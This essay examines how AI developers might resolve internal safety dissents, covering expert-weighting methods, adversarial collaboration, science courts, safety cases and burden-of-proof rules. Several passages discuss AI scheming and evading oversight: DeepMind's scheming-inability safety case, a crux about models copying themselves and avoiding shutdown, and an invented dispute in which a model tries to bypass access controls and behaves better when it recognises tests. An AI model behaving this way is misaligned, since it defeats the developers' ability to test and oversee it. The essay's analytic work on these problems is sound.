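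Earthquake scientists also have a common framework. Even when they disagree about a fault, they agree that the hazard depends on where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how the shaking travels. AI researchers who disagree about whether a model could deceive its developers may not even agree on which branches the logic tree should have. The procedure's defenders point out that the same framework can fit tsunamis and volcanoes, but in 2018 specialists thought they had too little experience to write detailed guidance for hazards other than earthquakes.

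After a study is complete, someone still has to decide whether to judge the plant by the average. If the regulator in the example above allowed a yearly chance of up to 1 in 4,000, the plant would pass on the average but fail under the model with 30 per cent of the weight. The regulator can also reject a study that followed every step, although this is highly unlikely according to the guidelines.

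### Cooke's classical model

SSHAC evaluators assign weights by judgement. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, assigns them by testing the experts. Experts answer calibration questions from their own field as well as the questions the decision-maker cares about (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.

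For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. She thinks the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the low number, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty correctly, 5 per cent of the true answers will fall below her low number, 45 per cent between the low and the middle, 45 per cent between the middle and the high, and 5 per cent above the high.

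Her weight depends on two scores:

weight ∝ calibration × information

Calibration measures how well her ranges match the true answers. Let p₁ to p₄ be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), s₁ to s₄ the actual shares, and N the number of questions. The analyst calculates

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

and then looks up the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. An expert whose score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight at all.

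The information score rewards narrow ranges, because someone who answers "between 0 and 100" every time will rarely be wrong but is not much help. If the plausible answers to a question span a width R, and her three numbers divide that span into pieces of widths w₁ to w₄, the score is

ln R + p₁ ln(p₁/w₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/w₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/w₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/w₄)

averaged over all the questions.

#### An example with two experts

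Suppose two experts disagree about how much an AI model would help novices with a difficult laboratory task. Expert A expects it to raise their success rate by 10 percentage points, and Expert B expects 30. Both first answer ten calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Expert A typically gives a range such as 30, 45 and 60, and Expert B gives one half as wide, such as 37.5, 45 and 52.5.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
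|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Calibration × information | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

The combined estimate is 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 30, or about 14 percentage points. A simple average would have been 20.

Expert B loses influence because four of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have. Ten questions is a small sample, and a dissenter in B's position might fairly complain about losing because of two near misses. If two of those four answers had landed just inside B's ranges, one at each end, B's calibration would have matched A's. B would then have received 64 per cent of the weight because B's ranges were narrower, and the combined estimate would have been about 23 points.

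Experts in real studies do not answer many more calibration questions than this. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 studies in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of calibration questions, about 13 each.

#### Does the weighting work?

Cooke's weights are usually compared with giving every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of them, but they were scored on the same questions used to calculate them. When Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80 per cent of the questions and scored them on the rest, the weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times.

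This is good evidence, with two reservations. The first is that Cooke helped to test his own method, and the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found a much less clear advantage in 2008, when he held questions back from an earlier set of studies. Cooke replied that removing one question at a time, as Clemen did, is biased because it gives extra weight to the experts who did worst on the missing question. The second is that all these tests use calibration questions. Researchers rarely learn the answers to a study's main questions, so they usually cannot check whether experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on those.

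#### Calibration questions for AI safety

AI safety probably has enough questions with known answers to assess experts in some disputes. A developer could ask its experts to predict the results of tests they have not seen, such as how many novices finished a task in an unpublished trial, or how often a monitoring system caught a deliberately planted attack. A large company could collect dozens of these questions in advance and reuse them, which would save time when someone filed a dissent. Starting without such a collection would be harder, and Hanea and Nane describe the method as "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

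Questions about AI catastrophes have no known answers to test experts against, and an expert who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into whether a model will one day act against its developer. Defenders of testing experts can reply that the same is true of other rare disasters, and that a tested expert is still a better choice than an untested one. That seems right for questions close to the calibration questions, such as what a model can do in a laboratory, but it is much less convincing for questions about human extinction.

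*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Some experts Alexander consulted do not think that forecasting AI is a special problem. If certain people do keep guessing too low, a calibration test should show this, provided the questions are about AI and recent enough.

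### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. Scientists usually do this by designing an experiment that both sides accept in advance. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version with people who disagreed about AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two equal groups. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptical group had two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, both groups read, debated online and by video, and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would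 most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
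| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two sides' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe barely converged, and many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. They agreed about how capable AI would become, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal to others.

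One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even resolving this question would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The institute noted that a single question was unlikely to close much more of the gap, since people who expected one answer to settle their dispute would already disagree less.

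Both groups also found it highly informative to know whether a participant's peers would change their minds. This is a problem for anyone who counts experts, because ten people who follow one another's views may provide little more evidence than one.

The exercise took place more than three years ago, so it is better evidence about how arguments change minds than about how dangerous AI now looks. The result is discouraging for a dissent process, because eight weeks is already slow for a decision about releasing a model, and these participants had no careers or product deadlines at stake.

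#### A narrower question

Defenders can reply that the exercise addressed an unusually hard question, which nobody can test before it is too late. Other collaborations have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 per cent reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, and 24 per cent reported that nobody had. Another 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, often that they now knew when each theory held.

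That could be enough for a dissent. The researcher who thinks a virology quiz misses practical skill only has to agree with her managers on a better test, and on what result would delay the release, before anyone runs it. They can still disagree about the future of humanity. If the test takes two weeks, the whole process might take a month. AI may also speed up the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help with a dispute in psychology.

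### The newer expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved to a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years without trying to make them agree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Resolving every disagreement between experts would therefore still leave a good deal of doubt.

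The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster was slightly more worried about this smaller kind of disaster, giving it a 70 per cent chance.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI progresses between now and 2030.

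| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not comparable with the 2023 ones, which concerned existential catastrophe. But splitting the question this way usefully separates disagreement about the pace of progress, which evidence will settle within a few years, from disagreement about what rapid progress would lead to.

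Small differences in wording can also change the results. The institute's report and its post *Introducing LEAP* originally presented answers about how other panellists would judge events as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the institute revised both after readers complained. In a dissent, whoever writes the questions would have similar influence over the results, so both sides should approve the wording.

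#### Forecasts by AI

A survey that takes three weeks to collect answers, and longer to analyse, might be just quick enough for a dissent. An AI forecaster can answer at once, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters, as Alexander points out, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Their forecasts are now of similar quality on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

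Most dissents involve a conditional question, though, such as how likely serious harm is if the company releases the model. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best people. An AI developer would also have to be careful about using its own model to forecast whether that model is dangerous.

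### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted scientists to rule on disputed facts in public. He proposed an institution for this in the journal *Science* in 1967, and in 1976 he chaired a task force of presidential advisers that worked out a procedure for a "science court". He meant the court for questions that science can answer, unlike the hearings Weinberg had recommended for questions it cannot.

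The procedure had roughly these steps:

1. Each side of a policy dispute appoints a scientist or engineer to argue its case.
2. Both sides accept a panel of judges, who are scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome. A referee keeps order.
3. Each side lists the factual statements that its case depends on. The other side accepts or challenges each one, and a mediator tries to narrow the differences.
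4. The two sides present evidence on the remaining statements and cross-examine each other.
5. The judges publish their findings on those statements, including what nobody yet knows. They make no recommendation about policy.

No US agency adopted the procedure. The best-known attempt was in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. Farmers who opposed the line did not want to limit the argument to technical questions such as its health effects, because they also objected to having it on their land. The two sides never agreed on terms.

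That episode illustrates the most common objection, that facts and values are hard to separate and that choosing which facts to examine is already a political act. Critics also worried that advocates would exaggerate their differences, that neutral judges would be hard to find, and that the public would treat a provisional finding as final. Kantrowitz replied that he was proposing an experiment and published findings would remain open to challenge. He later ran smaller versions at Dartmouth College, including one on missile defence.

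Some of these difficulties would be smaller inside a company. A governor could not make the farmers take part, but a dissenter has already chosen to take part, and her employer can require her managers to. Executives would still decide what risk to accept. Exchanging lists of statements might take only a few days, and it resembles the joint paper that NASA already requires. The researcher might state that the model did badly on the quiz because the testers prompted it poorly, and her managers might accept this or run the quiz again.

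A science court also needs no calibration questions, and of all these methods it comes closest to giving a verdict. But the verdict covers only the facts, and the company would still have to decide whether those facts amount to "significant" help. Neutral judges may also be scarce, because many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or a competitor, or have publicly taken a side.

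### When a range of probabilities settles a decision

A company can act without deciding which expert is right if every value in the range between their estimates leads to the same decision. Suppose two experts are as far apart about a dissent as the two groups in the 2023 exercise were about existential catastrophe. One gives a 20 per cent chance that the dissenter is right, and the other gives 0.12 per cent. As in the earlier examples, a delay costs $50 million and would prevent half the harm. The first expert should favour the delay if the harm would exceed $500 million, and the second only if it would exceed about $83 billion. Both should therefore favour it if the harm would be $100 billion, and neither should if it would be $400 million.

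Between those figures, the result depends on how the company combines the two estimates:

| Method | Combined chance | Harm needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | $1 billion |
| 10 per cent of the weight to the worried expert | 2.1% | $4.7 billion |
| Geometric mean (the square root of the two chances multiplied) | 1.5% | $6.5 billion |
| No weight to the worried expert | 0.12% | $83 billion |

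Giving the worried expert even a tenth of the weight lowers the threshold for stopping from $83 billion to less than $5 billion. A small weight on an extreme estimate can determine the outcome, which is a good reason for the SSHAC rule against giving an indefensible view a token weight. It also means that managers who choose the method after seeing the estimates can often choose the answer. A company that wants to use expert probabilities to decide dissents should therefore set the method, and the level of risk at which it will stop, before asking the experts.

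## Judging the argument and assigning the burden of proof

When experts disagree about the size of a hazard, a panel can sometimes decide the narrower question of whether the managers' argument for going ahead holds up. To reach a decision, it also needs a burden of proof, which is a rule about which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter.

### Safety cases

Managers can set out their argument as a safety case, which backs each claim about safety with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Since the 1990s, nobody has been allowed to run an offshore platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

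Under this approach, the operator chooses how to control a hazard and then has to convince the regulator that the method works. That makes safety cases attractive for AI, where few detailed rules exist. For the pressure vessel, a very short one might look like this:

- Main claim: the vessel is safe to run for two more years.
- Supporting claims: the wall will stay thicker than 9 millimetres, and inspectors would find any crack before it became dangerous.
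- Evidence: corrosion readings, and trials of the crack detector.
- Argument: thinning and slow cracking are the only ways this vessel could fail, so the supporting claims are enough.

Safety engineers call an objection that would invalidate the case a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which challenge the support for a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. Evidence that the corrosion readings came from the wrong part of the vessel would undercut the claim about the wall, while a new reading of 8.7 millimetres would rebut it.

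A dissent can take the same form. An engineer who fears that hydrogen is making the steel brittle can challenge the argument that thinning and slow cracking are the only ways the vessel could fail, without having to estimate the chance of a burst. Her managers then have to repair that step or give up the claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), reviewers mark a claim "unsupported" if they sustain an objection that only raises a doubt, and "false" if they sustain one that asserts the opposite of the claim. A panel can therefore find a claim unsupported without knowing whether the vessel would burst.

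This method works less well for someone who doubts the case as a whole. If a case has ten independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). An engineer could therefore accept each step on its own and still have a sound objection to the conclusion.

### Safety cases at AI developers

According to Feakins and colleagues, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In 2025 DeepMind published an unusually explicit one, in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

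*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They challenged the claim about stealth by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both accidents, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without any stealth.

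The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that an accident is different from sabotage that staff are looking for. But its safety case supported the claim about human stealth with little more than a short analogy, so the reviewers had found a real gap. They didn't have to agree with DeepMind about how likely an AI is to scheme to find it.

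They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. A dissenter would need to know this, because refuting an argument that nobody relied on would not change the decision.

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines that the company published with this statement and was starting to apply internally. Once the training team has written the safety case for a run, another team member writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the case and assessing the risk independently, and the training team has to respond.

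The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, but the person who wrote the dissent report cannot. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also set out reviews for later stages, before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

The dissent report is the closest thing to a formal dissent mechanism in these guidelines, but the company assigns someone to write it who may have no objection. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. The experiments used small groups working on a short exercise, so the finding may not apply to engineers. OpenAI could still get some of the benefit of real disagreement by letting any employee add a challenge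 to the report.

### The risk of confirmation bias

Whoever writes a safety case is trying to show that a system is safe, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) links this confirmation bias to severe accidents. In one such accident, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

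Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". They think AI developers are especially prone to it because they tend to write safety cases after the model exists and base them on a failure to find problems. Aircraft engineers start the safety case during design and use it to change the design. Starting early would also help dissenters, because an objection to a training plan is much easier to accept than an objection to a finished model.

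The usual remedy is to make people search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a full argument that the system is unsafe, called a countercase, and recording how each objection was answered. Outside reviewers also help, though they tend to arrive late. An employee with a serious objection has usually been there from the start, which is a good reason to connect the safety case to a dissent mechanism.

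### The eteplirsen dispute

Reviewers can also examine how an organisation reached its decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this in 2016, when its senior staff disagreed over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this fatal disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and eteplirsen is meant to help some of them make a shortened version.

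US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval if a drug changes a biological marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The main study of eteplirsen had only 12 boys. In a later study, the average dystrophin level of 12 boys rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the healthy level after 48 weeks. The law did not specify how much dystrophin would be enough to predict a benefit, and scientists did not know.

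Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve the drug because she thought even a small increase might help. Ellis Unger, who headed the office reviewing it, thought the increase was too small to matter and feared the FDA would be approving a "scientifically elegant placebo". An outside advisory committee had also voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

Unger appealed in July. A review board under Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, mainly examined the process. It found that the centre had given Unger a chance to make his case, but was concerned about how early and how closely Woodcock had been involved. Borio herself thought the evidence was too weak. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority on 16 September, and the FDA approved the drug three days later.

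The burden of proof shifted from the manufacturer, Sarepta, to Unger during this dispute. By law, Sarepta had to show that eteplirsen worked, but once Woodcock had decided in its favour, Unger had to persuade the commissioner not to defer to her. If the evidence could reasonably support either view, Unger was therefore bound to lose, even though the law meant that Sarepta should have lost. An organisation that puts the burden of proof on its managers can easily undo this by telling appeal panels to defer to them.

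Later evidence weakens the case for the approval but does not settle the matter. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. The FDA had required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm the benefit, with a final report due in 2021, but the trial was still running in 2024 while the company sold the drug. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two similar drugs, for boys with other mutations, had missed its main goal. The company thought the pandemic had affected the results. Those drugs had raised dystrophin by more than eteplirsen did in the 2016 data, so the failure casts some doubt on Woodcock's reasoning.

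Approving a drug on condition that someone tests it later is a sensible compromise if the tests happen. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### Standards for reasoning

US intelligence agencies have a written standard for judging arguments about things they cannot check. In 2002, most of them wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded a dissent. Congress ordered reforms in 2004. The resulting rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain why a judgement has changed. Analysts must use "likely" to mean a chance of roughly 55 to 80 per cent.

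The directive lists nine standards of this kind, and only one concerns the accuracy of the judgement. A reviewer can apply most of the others before anyone knows the outcome. In an AI dispute, a reviewer using them would quickly spot a safety report that omits an obvious alternative explanation for its test results.

In 2019, the philosopher Alexandru Marcoci and his colleagues had 15 people use these standards to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but combined ratings were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters. That supports the NRC's practice of appointing panels of three. Two well-reasoned reports can still reach opposite conclusions, and then the panel needs another way to decide.

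### Who loses when the evidence runs out

A burden of proof can make even a vague standard usable. British employers must do what is "reasonably practicable" to protect people from the risks of their work. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, an employer accused of failing in this duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in 2002, partly because employers should know what they could have done.

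The same reasoning applies to AI developers, whose managers usually control the data and computing power needed for tests. The burden should also depend on which mistake would be easier to reverse. Releasing a model a month late is easier to recover from than having it stolen, because a company can't easily get a stolen model back.

The two sides can agree on a minimum burden of proof without agreeing on the size of the hazard. As before, stopping is worthwhile when p × r × H > C. Suppose keeping a safeguard for another month costs $1 million and would prevent 80 per cent of the harm. If the harm would be $25 million, the company breaks even when the dissenter has a 5 per cent chance of being right (0.05 × 0.8 × $25 million = $1 million). If one side expects $25 million of harm and the other expects $25 billion, both should still want managers to be at least 95 per cent sure the dissenter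 is wrong before they remove the safeguard.

A rule that assigns the burden of proof also has to state how much proof is required. Before Challenger's launch, engineers felt they had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, which nobody could have done. If managers had to prove beyond doubt that a model was safe, they would always fail, and every dissenter would have a veto.

### An AI dispute from start to finish

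The following dispute and all its numbers are invented. An AI developer wants to let a new model change the company's code without a person approving each change. The danger is that the model will try to get around the access controls that keep it out of sensitive systems.

#### The position and the objection

On 1 March, the managers record their decision to start on 1 April. In their safety case, they claim that the model would try to get around the controls in fewer than 1 per cent of real opportunities. As evidence, they report that it tried twice in 1,000 tests.

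A researcher files a dissent two days later. She thinks the good results show only that the model recognises tests, and she wants to keep human approval until someone has run better ones. In 900 of the tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and both attempts came in the other 100. If recognising a test made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 100. Real developers share her worry, since OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

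Her objection is an undercutting defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

(A − B) / (A + B)

where A is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and B its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a well-behaved model has a 90 per cent chance of getting results this good. If a badly behaved model has only a 10 per cent chance, the measure is 0.8 and the tests are strong evidence. If a badly behaved model recognises most tests and so has an 80 per cent chance, the measure falls to 0.06 and the same results are worth almost nothing.

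#### The agreed summary

The two sides agree on a summary of the issues before the review begins, as in an NRC case. They accept the test counts and the company's 1 per cent limit, and they agree that the model sometimes recognises tests. They dispute whether the results predict how the model will behave in real work.

They leave out whether 1 per cent is low enough, which the researcher could contest in a separate dissent, and whether AI might one day escape human control. She thinks such an escape is fairly likely and her managers think it is absurd, but the panel can decide the case without knowing who is right.

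#### What would change each side's mind

The two sides agree that engineers should build 600 new tests from records of real work, so that the model is less likely to recognise them. They also agree beforehand on how to read the results:

| Attempts in 600 tests | What this shows, with 95 per cent confidence | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The true rate is below 1 per cent | The managers |
| 2 to 10 | The true rate could be above or below 1 per cent | Whoever does not bear the burden of proof |
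| 11 or more | The true rate is above 1 per cent | The researcher |

The new tests need checking too, or the losing side could blame them for the result. Engineers train a copy of the model to try to get around the controls in 5 per cent of opportunities unless it recognises a test. If the copy does not recognise the new tests as tests, it should make about 30 attempts in 600 opportunities. Engineers also give the copy the old tests.

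#### The panel and the burden of proof

On 8 March, the company appoints a panel of three people who had no part in the decision. A senior scientist from another team chairs it, one member comes from the researcher's list, and one comes from an outside evaluator. Suitable evaluators include Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

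The company's dissent policy puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a safeguard, which here means the managers. The panel records this, along with the table above, before the tests begin. The rule favours whatever arrangement already exists, so if the model had already been working without human approval, the researcher would have had to prove it was unsafe.

#### The decision

The copy, which was built to misbehave, made 28 attempts in the 600 new tests, so these tests seem convincing. At the same rate, it would have made about 50 attempts in the 1,000 old tests, but it recognised them and made only 3. It therefore did almost as well on the old tests as the real model, so the researcher was right that those tests proved very little.

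The real model makes 5 attempts in the new tests, a rate of 0.83 per cent. That is below the limit, but 5 attempts are too many to rule out a true rate above 1 per cent. On 22 March, the panel finds the managers' claim unsupported, though not false, and publishes its reasons to staff. Human approval stays in place. The researcher would have lost on the same evidence if the burden of proof had been on her.

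The managers can submit more tests. But if the model's true rate is 5 in 600, they would need nearly 10,000 tests to show that it is below 1 per cent, so improving the model would probably be quicker.

#### Reopening the case and using it as precedent

Either side can reopen the case if engineers retrain the model, if monitoring catches it trying to get around a control in real work, or if someone shows that the model recognises the new tests. OpenAI's guidelines go further for training runs, where a new problem that might invalidate a safety case triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that case. In the invented case, the managers have good reason to finish any further tests quickly, and more reason than Sarepta had, because the model cannot work alone until they do.

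In June, another team offers good test results as evidence that its model is safe. Under the March ruling, the team has to show that its tests would catch a copy of the model trained to misbehave, or explain why it shouldn't have to. As in common law, a later panel can narrow the rule, perhaps by exempting models that have no access to sensitive systems. After a few such rulings, the company could write the requirement into its safety policy, giving the next dissenter a codified standard to cite.

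#### Where judgement comes in

| Question that needs judgement | Who decides | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Is a rate of 1 per cent acceptable? | The executives who wrote the safety policy | Staff can contest the limit in a separate dissent |
| Who bears the burden, and how much proof is enough? | The board, when it adopts the dissent policy | It must decide before anyone files |
| Does the copy behave enough like a model that became dangerous by itself? | The panel | Specialists can check its written reasons |
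| Should the company go ahead despite the ruling? | The chief scientist | The board sees the ruling and the reasons for overriding it |
| Does a later case resemble this one? | The later panel | It must explain any departure |

The question about the copy is probably the hardest, because engineers taught the copy to misbehave, and a model that learned to misbehave by itself might be better at spotting tests. More of the same tests would not remove this doubt, so the panel has to judge how much it matters.

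The chief scientist could also misunderstand the case, especially if AI wrote much of the documentation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers write down what they do and don't understand about a safety case. Others could then test their understanding, for example by asking the chief scientist to predict what the panel would have decided after 12 attempts instead of 5. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for two trial scenarios but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.
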